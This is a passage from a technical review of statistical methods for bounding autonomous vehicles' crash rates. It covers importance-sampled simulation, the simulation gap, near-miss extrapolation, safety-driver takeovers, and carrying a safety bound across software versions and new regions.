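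Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained a neural network to decide when a surrounding car should make a dangerous manoeuvre. They used reinforcement learning, which adjusts behaviour according to a reward. The other cars drove normally, as did the chosen car at most moments, which kept the importance weights from becoming extreme. Since most driving gives no information about crashes, the researchers removed uneventful moments from the training data, which in one experiment made up 99.3% of all time steps.

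On 400 metres of a simulated two-lane motorway, reaching the chosen precision took 190 million tests with plain simulation and an average of 91,000 with the trained traffic, about 2,100 times fewer. The trained traffic made crashes about 20,000 times as frequent, but the number of tests fell by a smaller factor because the crashes had unequal weights. In a model of a German roundabout, the number of tests fell from 8.9 million to 3,760. The team also drove a real car with the open-source driving system Autoware on test tracks among virtual traffic.

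### Recent searches that only find failures

Warner and colleagues tested the commercial truck system in a motorway cut-in. They added errors to the truck's estimate of the other vehicle's position and ran two searches for errors that would cause a collision.

Adaptive stress testing trains a reinforcement-learning agent to choose the error at each moment. The agent receives a higher reward for more probable errors. If the run ends without a collision, it also receives a penalty, which is larger the farther the truck stayed from other vehicles. Diffusion-based failure sampling instead trains a network to generate whole sequences of errors. It keeps the 30% that brought the vehicles closest together, retrains the network on those, and repeats.

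Plain simulation produced no collisions in 2,000 runs. After training, adaptive stress testing caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 runs and the diffusion method in 3.1%. The diffusion method found more probable and more varied errors than adaptive stress testing, whose agent kept repeating a few similar patterns (mode collapse). The researchers attributed five of the diffusion method's nine collisions to the planner and considered the other four physically unavoidable.

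The paper has "importance sampling" in its title but doesn't estimate a collision rate. The 94.6% applies to the agent's errors, not real ones. Even the assumed distribution of errors is a deliberately pessimistic limit on how bad the sensors may be. The 2,000 runs without a collision support an upper bound of about 1.5 collisions per 1,000 runs, but only for this cut-in and this distribution of errors.

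*Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Naziri and Stocco, 2025) looks for failures close to near misses. Its tool, Foresee, takes a crash-free CARLA simulation, cuts out the riskiest seconds, and reruns them with a different vehicle or a changed steering angle. It found 129% more failures than choosing the moments at random and 38% more than an existing failure predictor. Restarting from a dangerous moment resembles splitting, but Foresee doesn't track how probable its changes are, so its results don't give a failure rate either.

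A developer can fix the failures from either study without knowing how often they occur. But counting them doesn't let an assessor judge whether a car meets a limit, because a better search finds more failures in the same policy.

### Failures that the sampler misses

Suppose the policy in the cut-in example also fails in 4 out of a million ordinary runs, because it doesn't recognise a low trailer in certain light. Its true failure probability is then 5 in a million, with tight cut-ins accounting for 1. The developer doesn't know about the trailers and again draws tight cut-ins in half of 20,000 runs. There is a 96% chance that none of the 10,000 ordinary runs contains a trailer failure. If none does, the estimate is about one in a million, a fifth of the true rate, with a standard error of 10%. The developer calculates the standard error from the failures in the sample, so it doesn't account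 for a type of failure that never appeared.

The other 4% of repetitions usually contain one trailer failure. Its weight is about 2, 10,000 times that of a cut-in failure, and it raises the estimate to about 101 in a million. The estimator is still unbiased because the average over all repetitions is the correct 5 in a million, but hardly any single result is close to 5.

Feng and colleagues saw an underestimate of this kind. When they trained the traffic network on runs it generated itself, the estimated crash rate was too low, even though the network seemed to be improving because it caused more and more crashes. Training it on runs from a fixed sampler solved the problem. They could confirm this because they had also run 234 million plain tests.

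The results of O'Kelly and colleagues may reflect the same problem. They compare the learned sampler with plain simulation at eight combinations of policy and threshold, and the sampler's estimate is lower in seven. In one comparison for the camera policy, the sampler gives 1.9 dangerous events per 10,000 runs (standard error 0.3) and plain simulation gives 4.3 (standard error 0.9). The comparisons aren't independent, because the thresholds share the same runs. Chance could explain much of the difference, but a sampler that missed some types of failure would also produce this pattern.

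### Checks on the sampler

An assessor can first check that the weights average 1 over all runs, including those without a failure. The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², shows whether a few large weights dominate. The assessor can also check whether one or two failures contribute most of the estimate. The sampler in the trailer example passes all three checks, with an average weight of 1, an effective sample size of about 10,000, and the same weight for every observed failure. These checks can reveal an unstable estimate, but not a failure missing from the sample.

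Mixing the real distribution f into the sampler gives better protection. If half the runs come from f, no weight can exceed 2, so a surprising failure can't have an enormous weight. The runs from f also test the policy in situations the search ignored. But 10,000 of these runs without a failure only show that the failure rate is at most 3 in 10,000, which is 300 times the estimate of one in a million. The developer would need 750,000 of them to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one trailer failure.

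No sampler avoids this problem entirely. A sampler that draws some situations more often must draw others less often, and if the policy fails in those others, plain simulation would find the failures sooner. An assessor who knows nothing about where the policy fails therefore still needs about three million failure-free runs to support a bound of one in a million.

The assessor can reduce that number by showing that failures outside the oversampled situations are impossible. For instance, a car can't hit a vehicle 300 metres away within the next second. Feng and colleagues use such a measure to decide which moments matter. The argument works for collisions but not for every dangerous decision, because a policy can brake for no reason on an empty road.

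Independent searches that start from different points or use different danger scores can also find failures that the first search missed. If they all find the same failures, this is only weak evidence that no others exist, because they can all miss the same ones, just as two reviewers can miss the same dark video. The danger score influences which failures a search finds. O'Kelly and colleagues measured time to collision from the centre of the car, so sideswipes scored as more dangerous than front or rear collisions, and their sampler produced many sideswipes.

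A neural policy may have many small, scattered groups of failures instead of two large ones. Suppose failures with a total probability of 4 in a million are spread over 4,000 unrelated situations, each with a probability of one in a billion. Even a search that finds 100 of these situations covers only 2.5% of the total failure probability. The cross-entropy samplers in these studies shift one cluster of situations towards danger, so they can't cover thousands of separate clusters.

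Searches also assume that harder situations bring a policy closer to failure. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, tested eight open autopilots and found that most could pass a difficult test but fail an easier one. If a policy handles a gap of 10 metres but fails at 14, a search that keeps shortening the gap can move past the failure.

### What a scenario pass rate leaves out

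Developers often report the share of test scenarios their policy passes. Suppose it passes 990 out of 1,000. If the ten failures represent one in a million real encounters, they matter little. If they represent 5% of encounters, the policy could fail once in 20. The pass rate is 99% in both cases. It can also rise because engineers have tuned the policy on those scenarios.

In their 2025 paper on scenario-based testing, Zhao and colleagues point out that testing every scenario on a list still leaves the remaining risk unknown. A scenario such as "a car cuts in at 10 to 20 metres a second" includes endless combinations of speed, distance and weather. The developer's choice of where to divide these ranges is partly arbitrary, and dividing them more finely lowers the coverage from the same tests. Even if the tester draws a case at random, one pass shows with 95% confidence only that the policy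 fails in at most 95% of the scenario's cases.

Some tests are too easy to show whether a policy makes safe decisions. Li and colleagues give the example of a car that approaches a green light and can get through without changing speed. It passes whether it has noticed the light or is driving recklessly. Tests can also be too hard. If another car cuts in so late that no braking could prevent a crash, the crash doesn't show that the policy made a bad decision.

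Targeted tests can still help more than random ones in repairing a fault if they are more likely to trigger it. Suppose a fault causes a failure in one of 10,000 random tests and one of 1,000 targeted tests. If developers run 1,000 tests and completely repair the fault if it appears, the expected failure rate falls to 90% of the original with random tests and 37% with targeted ones.

An assessor who knows the scenario frequencies can combine the results as in the stratified road test. Suppose 100 scenarios each make up about 1% of encounters, and the policy completes a million random runs of each without a failure. The upper bound on the failure rate across the listed scenarios is about 3 in 100 million. But if 0.1% of encounters fit none of the scenarios, the assessor has no evidence about them and has to allow for a failure in every one. The overall bound is then about 1 in 1,000, and more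 simulation of the listed scenarios won't lower it.

The assessor can estimate the share of encounters the list misses from recorded driving. If 3,000 randomly chosen encounters all fit the list, at most 0.1% of encounters fall outside it, with 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to one in 100,000 takes 300,000 encounters that all fit. A road test of 300,000 encounters without a failure would support the same limit on the policy's failure rate, without a list or a simulator. But recordings can come from any car, including one with a human driver, and the developer can reuse them for the next version of the policy as long as traffic stays the same.

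## Relate simulated failures and near misses to real crashes

More simulation gives a more precise estimate of a policy's simulated failure rate, but doesn't show how far that rate is from the real one. To find out, assessors can compare simulated and real runs of the same encounters. They can also estimate the real rate without a simulator, by extrapolating from near misses or safety drivers' takeovers. When failures are very rare, all of these methods have too little real data.

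### The simulation gap

The simulation gap is the difference between the failure rate in simulation and the rate in the same situations on the road:

real failure rate = simulated failure rate + simulation gap

To measure the gap between failure rates on the road and in simulation, engineers record an encounter on the road, rebuild it in the simulator and run the same version of the policy again. A pair of runs is a mismatch if the policy fails in only one of them. The gap is the share of encounters in which the policy fails only on the road, minus the share in which it fails only in simulation.

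Mismatches between simulation and the road can cancel out. Suppose that in 10,000 encounters the policy fails five times only on the road and five times only in the simulator. The estimated gap between the two failure rates is zero, although the simulator reproduced none of those five road failures. If the developer repairs the five simulated failures, the simulated rate falls but the real rate may not. For an upper bound on the real rate, the assessor should therefore add the share of encounters that fail only on the road to the simulated rate, without subtracting the share that fail only in simulation.

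### Where the gap comes from

A simulator has to generate camera, radar and lidar data, and a learned policy can be sensitive to small errors in that data. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) lists lighting, surface textures and friction among the causes of the gap between simulation and reality in robotics. Replaying recorded sensor data avoids having to generate it, but the recording may not match what another car's sensors would measure. According to Betschinske and colleagues, a sensor's resolution, its mounting position and the car's vibration can all affect its measurements.

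Other road users' reactions are harder to reproduce. In the simplest kind of replay, the other cars follow their recorded paths whatever the tested car does. If the tested car brakes earlier than the original car did, the car behind may drive into it. Traffic models in which the other cars do react can still get extreme behaviour wrong. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) compares a model in which random variation in driving follows a Gaussian distribution with one in which it follows a power law, which makes extreme behaviour more likely. The Gaussian model produced significantly fewer crashes than real statistics show, while the power-law model's crash rate did not differ significantly from the real one.

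Some situations, such as floods, are missing from the simulator if nobody has programmed them. Others occur at the wrong frequency because recorded driving contains too few crashes to learn from. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) describes a simulator that gives each driver a probability of making certain errors, then adjusts these probabilities until the mix of crash types matches real statistics. The adjustment assumes that doubling the frequency of an error doubles the crashes it causes. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) retrieves real crashes that fit the current scene and uses them to guide the simulated cars. Both methods should make simulated traffic more realistic, but records of crashes between human drivers may not show how people react to a driverless car.

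### Correcting a simulator with paired tests

When the quantity of interest isn't rare, engineers can use a small number of paired runs to correct a large simulation. Let Fᵢ be the policy's real score in encounter i and Gᵢ its simulated score in the same encounter. The engineers have n such pairs, plus k further simulated encounters with scores G′ⱼ. They estimate the average real score as

μ̂ = (1/n) Σ (Fᵢ − βGᵢ) + (β/k) Σ G′ⱼ

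This is the method of control variates, where β is the weight given to the simulator. With β = 1 it becomes prediction-powered inference, which combines a few reliable labels with many machine predictions. For example, astronomers can combine a small set of galaxies classified by people with a much larger set classified by software.

Suppose the policy brakes too late in 12 of 200 real encounters (6%) and in 9 when the same 200 are simulated (4.5%). In 20,000 further simulated encounters, it brakes too late 5% of the time. With β = 1, the estimate is (6% − 4.5%) + 5% = 6.5%. This is higher than the 6% measured on the road because the 200 encounters were slightly easier than average in the simulator.

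If the engineers choose β in advance and draw both sets of encounters from the same source, the estimate is unbiased however poor the simulator is, because the simulated averages cancel. A poor simulator affects only the precision. With the best β, the variance is

Var(μ̂) = [Var(F)/n] × [1 − ρ² × k/(k + n)]

where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated scores. If ρ is 0.9 and there are far more simulated runs than pairs, the second bracket is 1 − 0.81. The variance falls to 19%, so 190 pairs are worth 1,000 real tests. With only five extra simulated runs per pair, it falls to about 33%.

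Setting β to 1 does little harm at a correlation of 0.9. But if real and simulated scores have the same variance, it gives no benefit at a correlation of 0.5 and makes the estimate worse below that.

### Savings in driving and robotics

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, applied control variates to real driving. Their simulator rebuilds recorded scenes and can render new camera views if the car leaves its original path. They measured the car's closest distance to another vehicle in 138 real encounters at intersections, repeated these encounters in simulation, and added 781 simulated runs. The real and simulated distances had a correlation of 0.995, and the variance of the estimate fell by 82.9%. Without simulation, they would have needed 807 real encounters for the same precision. With 75 pairs of real and simulated encounters on curvy roads, the variance of the estimate for the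 same measure fell by 69.5%.

The method helped much less with a four-legged robot. The correlation between its simulated and real errors in following a commanded speed was only 0.07, so 400 extra simulated runs hardly reduced the variance. The researchers then used 50 of their 200 pairs to train a function that predicts the real error from the simulated error and the command, which raised the correlation to 0.62. They say matching the result without simulation would take 38% more real tests, but this figure seems to leave out the 50 training pairs. The variance fell by only about 6%, roughly what 12 more real tests would achieve.

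Badithela and colleagues used prediction-powered inference to test how well a robot arm picks up unfamiliar objects. For one policy, real and simulated results had a correlation of 0.72, and 60 paired trials plus up to 700 extra simulations reduced the hardware trials needed by more than 25%. For a second policy, the correlation was 0.59 and the reduction was just over 20%. When they left out the second policy's hardest starting position, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and simulation no longer reduced the number of hardware trials. The extra simulated objects came from a different collection than the real ones, so the experiment only approximately met the method's requirement that both come from the same source.

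The two studies also differ in how reliable their confidence intervals are. Control variates require an estimate of the variance, and that estimate can be too low when there are few pairs. In a trial between two simulators, Badithela and colleagues found signs that control-variate intervals covered the true value less often with more simulated runs. Badithela and colleagues' own intervals are valid for any number of pairs. In the same trial, these were still narrower at stricter confidence levels than intervals calculated without the extra simulated runs, while control-variate intervals were not.

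All of these savings apply to averages, such as the average distance or score. Luo and colleagues note that their method doesn't cover tail risk. For rare failures, the correlation between simulated and real outcomes depends almost entirely on the failures. It is about 0.9 if the simulator reproduces 90% of the real failures and adds as many false ones as it misses. But if the policy fails once in a million encounters, 10,000 pairs of simulated and real encounters have a 99% chance of containing no real failure, so engineers can't tell whether the correlation is 0.9 or zero.

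### The floor on the gap

Suppose 10,000 independent pairs show no mismatch. By the rule of three, the policy could still fail on the road but not in simulation in up to 3 out of 10,000 encounters. If importance sampling has put the simulated failure rate at one in a million, the bound on the real rate is about 301 in a million. More simulated runs wouldn't reduce the 300 in a million that comes from possible mismatches between simulation and the road.

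The assessor needs three million pairs without a mismatch to reduce the bound on the gap to one in a million. Each pair includes a real encounter in which the policy drove. If none of those three million encounters contains a failure, they support a bound of one in a million on the real failure rate without any simulator.

The assessor could instead estimate s, the share of real failures that the simulator reproduces. The real rate is then at most the simulated rate divided by s. If the simulator reproduces all 29 real failures in a random sample, s is at least 90% with 95% confidence, and the real rate is at most 11% higher than the simulated one. But if the policy fails once in a million encounters, collecting 29 failures takes about 29 million encounters. Developers have plenty of failures from older versions, but to use them they have to assume that the simulator reproduces the new version's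 failures as well as the old ones.

### A new policy in a validated simulator

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that this assumption can fail, and conclude that validating a simulator is as hard as validating the policy. Suppose engineers have shown that a simulator gives the right accident probability for a policy π to within one in a billion. They then replace π with a new policy, π′, which has a one in 100 million chance of doing something odd that confuses human drivers and causes an accident. The simulator may not model the drivers' reaction, because π never provoked it. It would then miss an accident probability ten times the permitted error, even though it was correctly validated for π.

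The example proves that validating a simulator for one policy doesn't guarantee that it is accurate for another. It doesn't show that such errors are common, and a simulator that has worked for many versions will probably work for a minor update. But that record isn't enough to certify a limit of one in 100 million, because ruling out that rate takes about 300 million real cases without a failure. The argument matters less for common failures. If the limit is one in 1,000 encounters, 3,000 new pairs without a mismatch can show that the new policy's gap is no larger than that.

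### Validating components separately

The same paper proposes a way to avoid testing the whole car for billions of hours. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues would use RSS, their formal rules for safe distances, to guarantee that the car's decisions don't cause accidents, and would test perception separately on recorded data. They claim about 100,000 hours of recordings can support a rate of one death per billion hours, provided at least two independent subsystems can detect each object.

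As a simplified example, suppose each of two subsystems misses a dangerous object in one hour out of 31,600. If they fail independently, both fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. Showing with 95% confidence that one subsystem misses objects this rarely takes about 95,000 hours without a miss, and the same recordings can be used to test both.

The saving depends entirely on the two subsystems failing independently. If heavy rain blinds both once in 10 million hours, the combined failure rate is 100 times the target, yet 100,000 hours of recordings would have only a 1% chance of including such a failure. Betschinske and colleagues therefore require an analysis of the weaknesses the subsystems share, for which the assessor needs detailed knowledge of the system's design. They also doubt that a fully independent second channel is usually practical for a function as complex as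 emergency braking.

ISO 21448 offers another way to divide the problem, by separating how often a trigger occurs from how often the system then fails. Suppose a pedestrian crosses in front of the car once every ten miles, and the car may miss at most one pedestrian per million miles. It may then miss at most one pedestrian in 100,000, and showing this takes 300,000 crossings without a miss. At one crossing every ten miles, those crossings take three million miles, as many as the direct test. The developer saves miles only by collecting the crossings more efficiently. Human-driven cars could record them in 30,000 miles on streets with ten crossings a mile, and engineers could replay the recordings to test later versions of the system. For this to work, the crossings on those streets would have to be as hard to detect as those in the rest of the operating domain.

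Component tests can therefore need much less data for questions that a recording can answer, such as whether the perception system detects a pedestrian. But a recording can't show how a human driver would have reacted if the car had behaved differently, so it wouldn't reveal the fault in π′. The RSS guarantee doesn't rule out this fault either, because it covers only accidents that the car is to blame for under RSS's rules, and an action can obey those rules and still confuse people.

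### Extrapolating from near misses

Near misses are real events, so they have no simulation gap, and they are much more common than crashes. But according to the review *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026), a count of near misses isn't enough to tell how likely a crash is. The ratio of crashes to near misses may differ between cars and places, so multiplying the count by a fixed ratio may give the wrong crash rate. Extreme value theory instead estimates the crash rate from how the severity of near misses varies. According to *Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018), Songchitruksa and Tarko used this approach in 2006 to relate near misses to right-angle crashes at urban intersections, and one of its advantages is that it needs no crash records.

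The assessor first records the shortest time to collision in each encounter and sets a threshold u, such as 1.5 seconds. Every encounter below the threshold is a near miss, and its excess y is the amount by which it falls short of u. If the threshold is severe enough, the excesses approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution:

P(excess > y) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the scale and ξ the shape of the tail. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ). If ξ is negative, the tail ends at a finite excess, and if it is positive, extreme values are more common. A crash has a time to collision of zero, so its excess is u. The crash rate is therefore

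crash rate = near-miss rate × (1 + ξu/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Suppose a car has 100 near misses in 10,000 miles, with u = 1.5 seconds, σ = 0.3 seconds and ξ = −0.1. The bracket is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and its tenth power is 1/1,024. About one near miss in 1,024 would then be a crash, or one crash per 102,400 miles. The assessor has estimated this rate from about a tenth of that distance, possibly without seeing a crash.

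The result is very sensitive to ξ. With 100 near misses, the standard error of ξ is about 0.09, which is barely small enough to distinguish the three values in the table. Each row uses the σ that gives an average excess of 0.27 seconds.

| ξ | σ (seconds) | Near misses per crash | Miles per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.273 | 245 | 24,500 |
| −0.1 | 0.300 | 1,024 | 102,400 |
| −0.2 | 0.327 | 249,000 | 24.9 million |

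The estimates in the first and last rows differ by a factor of 1,000. An assessor who reports only the middle row greatly overstates the method's precision. With ξ = −0.2, the tail ends just beyond the point of collision, so crashes are almost impossible.

A threshold of five seconds would include ordinary driving, which doesn't tell us much about the tail, but a threshold of half a second might leave only a few cases. The assessor can try several thresholds and look for a range in which ξ stays roughly constant. In the example, lowering the threshold to 1.2 seconds should leave about 35 near misses and the same ξ, but the standard error of ξ would rise to about 0.15. The test plan has to include the rule for choosing the threshold, because a developer could otherwise pick the threshold that predicts the fewest crashes.

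### Comparisons with recorded crashes

Betschinske and colleagues describe work by Åsljung and others that predicted collisions from ordinary driving data. The predictions agreed with traffic statistics, and the method needed far less driving than a standard test. However, the results depended strongly on how the researchers measured danger.

In *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026) combined extreme value theory with simulation to predict crash frequency. They simulated an hour of traffic at each of five signalised junctions in Leeds, five times with a standard rule-based driver model and five times with a model trained on more than 1,000 hours of recorded traffic. They then compared their predictions with the crashes police recorded at those junctions from 2021 to 2023.

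Crash predictions based on the learned model's near misses were in line with the records. The rule-based model's near misses gave no meaningful predictions, presumably because the researchers hadn't calibrated that model to these junctions. The learned model also produced crashes, but counting these directly predicted the real crash frequency poorly. A simulator with realistic near misses can therefore still produce unrealistic crashes, so an assessor who validates only the near misses can't assume that the simulator's crash rate is right.

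Five junctions are a small sample, and their real crash rates are uncertain. If a junction had three crashes in three years, the 95% interval for its crash rate is about 0.2 to 2.9 a year, so different predictions could agree with its record. These junctions also had human drivers, whose near misses may turn into crashes differently from a learned policy's. Data from automated cars are starting to appear. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* describes a 2025 study by Anis and others that used these cars' perception data to estimate crash risk on main roads in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. Such data omit any object the car failed to detect.

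### Crashes without milder versions

Extreme value theory assumes that crashes are the far end of the same process that produces near misses. *Road safety of passing maneuvers* states that this process must behave smoothly enough to extrapolate to unobserved levels. Late braking fits this condition fairly well, because a car that often brakes slightly late will sometimes brake much too late, and the milder cases show how quickly the probability falls as the delay grows.

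A crash into an object that the car never detects doesn't fit this pattern. If a dark trailer blocks the lane and the policy doesn't detect it, the car doesn't brake at all. The trailers it does detect cause no near misses, so the time to collision stays comfortably long in every encounter except the crash, when it falls to zero.

Suppose the car in the worked example also hits an undetected object once every 50,000 miles on average. There is an 82% chance that its 10,000-mile record contains no such crash. In that case, the near misses are the same as before and the prediction is still one crash per 102,400 miles, but the true rate is one per 33,600. Recording more near misses from late braking would narrow the prediction's uncertainty without correcting this error.

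Some undetected objects still produce near misses, such as when a pedestrian jumps clear or the car narrowly passes a cyclist. An independent sensor could record these, and the assessor should analyse them separately from cases of late braking. However, they mostly show how often other people avoid the car, so the assessor has to test detection directly for objects that can't move out of the way, such as trailers.

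### Takeovers by safety drivers

The number of takeovers can fall while the risk of a crash rises. This matters because a takeover looks like a near miss that someone has already labelled, and developers can present a falling number as evidence of progress. Suppose one version of a policy causes 100 takeovers in 100,000 miles. In 99 of them, the car hesitates while merging, which would lead to a crash in one of every 10,000 cases if the safety driver didn't take over. In the remaining one, the car fails to detect a pedestrian, which would lead to a crash in half of cases. Over the same distance, the next version hesitates 10 times and fails to detect a pedestrian twice. Takeovers have fallen by 88%, but the expected number of crashes without a safety driver has risen from about 0.5 to 1.

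Repairs can easily have this effect because they tend to remove common faults first. A company can also report fewer takeovers without changing its software by telling its drivers to intervene later.

Zhao and colleagues accept forecasts of the takeover rate as a planning tool but argue against basing safety decisions on them. These forecasts often extrapolate far beyond the data. If takeovers halve every year, it takes 13 years to get from one per 10,000 miles to one per 100 million. A good fit to the first few years can't show whether the rarest faults will disappear at the same pace.

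Individual takeovers are more useful than the trend in their number. Engineers can reconstruct each one in simulation, estimate the probability of a crash if the safety driver had not intervened, and add up these probabilities. The total would be higher for the second version in the example than for the first, even though the second had 88 fewer takeovers. But the simulation gap affects every probability, and the total omits any danger that the safety driver missed.

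## Carry the bound to new software, places and conditions

A bound from test miles applies to the software version that drove them and the mix of conditions it drove in. Both keep changing as developers retrain the policy, expand to new cities and drive in new seasons. Distribution shift is a change in conditions between testing and later use, and even a small shift can multiply a low event rate.

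### When a rare condition becomes common

Suppose a policy makes one dangerous decision per 10 million miles in ordinary conditions and one per 10,000 miles in freezing fog. If fog makes up 0.1% of driving, the overall rate is

0.999/10,000,000 + 0.001/10,000 ≈ 2.0 per 10 million miles

If the company expands into a region where fog makes up 2% of driving, the rate becomes

0.98/10,000,000 + 0.02/10,000 ≈ 21 per 10 million miles

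The rate has risen about tenfold, from one per 5 million miles to one per 477,000, although the policy is the same and 98% of its driving is still ordinary.

Two standard inequalities limit how far the rate can rise. Let P(x) be the share of miles of type x in the test, Q(x) their share in the new use, and h(x) the probability of a dangerous decision in such a mile. The overall rates are R_P = Σ P(x)h(x) and R_Q = Σ Q(x)h(x). Since h(x) can't exceed 1,

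R_Q ≤ R_P + TV(P, Q), where TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |Q(x) − P(x)|

TV is the total variation distance, the share of driving that would have to change type to turn one mix into the other. In the example it is 0.019, because fog gains 1.9 percentage points. The inequality therefore allows a new rate as high as about one dangerous decision per 53 miles, 9,000 times the true rate, because it must hold even for a policy that fails in every extra foggy mile. For a rate of 2 per 10 million, the inequality would be useful only if the two mixes differed by no more than a few miles in 10 million, and nobody could confirm that without recording millions of miles.

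The other inequality caps the density ratio, which is the new share of each type of mile divided by its share in the test. If Q(x) is at most C times P(x) for every x, then

R_Q ≤ C × R_P

Fog has become 20 times as common, so C is 20 and the new rate is at most 40 per 10 million miles, or one per 250,000, which is within a factor of two of the true rate. This inequality works at low rates because it multiplies the old rate instead of adding to it. But C has to cap the increase for every type of mile that affects the risk. If fog at night has become 100 times as common, C is at least 100, even if fog overall is only 20 times as common.

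### Reweighting, and conditions nobody tested

An assessor who recorded the conditions of each test mile can often reuse the results. For a test without events, the stratified bound is 3.0 times the largest wᵢ/mᵢ, where wᵢ is a condition's share of real miles and mᵢ is the number of test miles driven in that condition. For a new city, the assessor replaces each wᵢ with the condition's share of miles there.

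*Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) derives this formula for systems that shut down nuclear reactors. Its example has 3,000 tests without a failure, spread over five classes of event, with only six tests in the rarest class. If that class grows from 0.2% to 10.2% of use, the bound on the failure probability rises about fortyfold, from 0.1% to 4%. Six tests without a failure can't rule out a failure probability of 39% in that class, and 10.2% of 39% is 4%.

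Another 300 clean tests of the rarest class would restore the original bound for this change. If the next-rarest class grew by ten percentage points instead, the bound would rise by a factor of about 2.3, and those tests wouldn't help. Adding 300 tests to each of the five classes, 1,500 in total, would cover an increase of up to ten points in any of them. Testers can therefore prepare for an uncertain future mix with fairly few extra tests, as long as they know which classes exist.

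Reweighting fails for a condition with no test miles. Suppose 2% of driving in a new city is beside tram tracks, and the old city had no trams. The test record can't rule out a dangerous decision in every one of those miles, so the bound can't be lower than one per 50 miles. The developer has to test beside tram tracks. For a limit of one dangerous decision per 10,000 miles, 600 miles there without a dangerous decision are enough (3.0 × 0.02 × 10,000), provided the other conditions also have enough test miles.

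The first Ariane 5 rocket shows that software with a good record can fail in new conditions. Part of its software came from Ariane 4, where it had worked. Ariane 5 flew a faster trajectory, and one measurement became too large for the old code to convert. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) put the chance that the initial control system would destroy the rocket at 100%.

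The conditions also have to mean the same thing in both places. Rain on well-drained motorways may be easier to drive in than rain on cobbles, and a single category for rain would hide the difference. *CUBICS* (2026) keeps a separate failure probability for each situation, which at least makes such assumptions visible. In the keynote talk *Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles*, Popov (2026) also separated claims about a fleet on average from claims about a particular car. Passengers in a taxi that works only in the foggy region face a higher risk than the fleet's average, because that taxi drives in a different mix of conditions.

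### What retraining can change

Retraining can improve a policy on average but make it worse in one situation. Suppose version 5.2 makes one dangerous decision per 20,000 miles everywhere. Version 5.3 makes one per 40,000 miles on most roads but one per 2,000 near schools, which account for 1% of miles. Version 5.3 is better on average, with one per 33,600 miles, but ten times as dangerous as version 5.2 near schools. A 30,000-mile test of version 5.3 includes about 300 miles near schools and has an 86% chance of finding no dangerous decision there.

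This can happen because the same weights control the policy's behaviour in every situation, so training on new motorway merges can also change how the car reacts to a child at the kerb. Bishop and his co-authors warn that repairs to a machine-learning system might make its failure rate rise and fall without lasting improvement.

The Boeing 737 MAX was a new version of an aircraft with a long service record, but that record contained no evidence about the MAX's new flight-control software. The software contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) cites the MAX as an example of how badly an assessment made before operation can fail.

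### Discard, pool or replay the old miles

The simplest approach is to discard all miles driven by earlier versions. This prevents old results from misleading the assessor, but each new version then needs its own full test. The 30,000-mile test took the 20-car fleet 13 days, so a developer that updates its software every week would never finish testing one version before releasing the next.

Pooling the miles of all versions requires less new testing but is much riskier. Suppose version 5.2 has driven 27,000 miles without a dangerous decision and version 5.3 another 3,000. The pooled record supports a bound of one dangerous decision per 10,000 miles, but that bound applies to the mileage-weighted average of the two versions' rates. If 5.3 makes one dangerous decision every 2,000 miles on average, it still has a 22% chance of driving 3,000 miles without one. The miles driven by 5.3 alone support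 a bound of only one per 1,000 miles.

Philip Koopman, a safety engineer who often criticises the industry's statistics, gives an example in the Center for Auto Safety's *Start your own robo-taxi company with Phil Koopman*. If a company drove 300 million miles without a death and then made a change that left its cars a tenth as safe as a human driver, the mileage total wouldn't reveal the drop in safety.

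Replaying recorded drives through the new version tests the actual software. Wherever it makes the same decisions as the old version, the old outcome still applies. Suppose version 5.3 behaves differently at 40 points in 30,000 recorded miles. Engineers can examine those 40 and reject the update if any is dangerous. But once the new version brakes earlier or takes another lane, the engineers have to simulate the rest of the encounter, which brings back the simulation gap. They also have to leave out any logs that developers used to train the new version. I would use replay to stop bad updates before driving new road miles, but not to replace those miles.

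An assessor could instead claim that the new version is no worse than the old one. If that were certain, all the old miles could count as the new version's, and any error would overstate how often it makes dangerous decisions. It is never certain, so the calculation has to include the chance that the new version is worse.

### Conservative inference with two rates

Zhao and colleagues extended conservative Bayesian inference to this case in a 2020 paper. The single-rate method needs a prior confidence θ that the event rate is at or below a target ε, and a floor f on the rate. The two-rate method applies θ to the old software and f to both the old and the new. It adds φ, the assessor's confidence that the new software's event rate is no higher than the old software's. It also requires that the old software has driven n₁ miles and the new software n₂ miles, both without an event.

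In the worst prior that fits these beliefs, there are only three possibilities. Zhao and colleagues prove that the confidence that the new version meets the limit L is then at least A/(A + B + D), where, to a close approximation,

A = (φ + θ − 1) × e^(−ε(n₁ + n₂))

B = (1 − θ) × e^(−L(n₁ + n₂))

D = (1 − φ) × e^(−f·n₁ − L·n₂)

A stands for the case where both versions meet the target, B for the case where both are just over the limit, and D for the case where the old version is almost perfect and the new one is just over the limit. Clean miles by either version make B less likely. Only clean miles by the new version make D much less likely, because an almost perfect old version would have had a clean record anyway. If φ is no greater than 1 − θ, A disappears and the method gives no confidence.

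The paper applies this to the human death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, with θ set to 0.9 and a target of one hundredth of that rate. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough for 95% confidence in that version. If φ is 1, the new version needs no miles of its own. If φ is 0.99, it needs about 19 million miles without a death, and if φ is 0.8, roughly 170 million.

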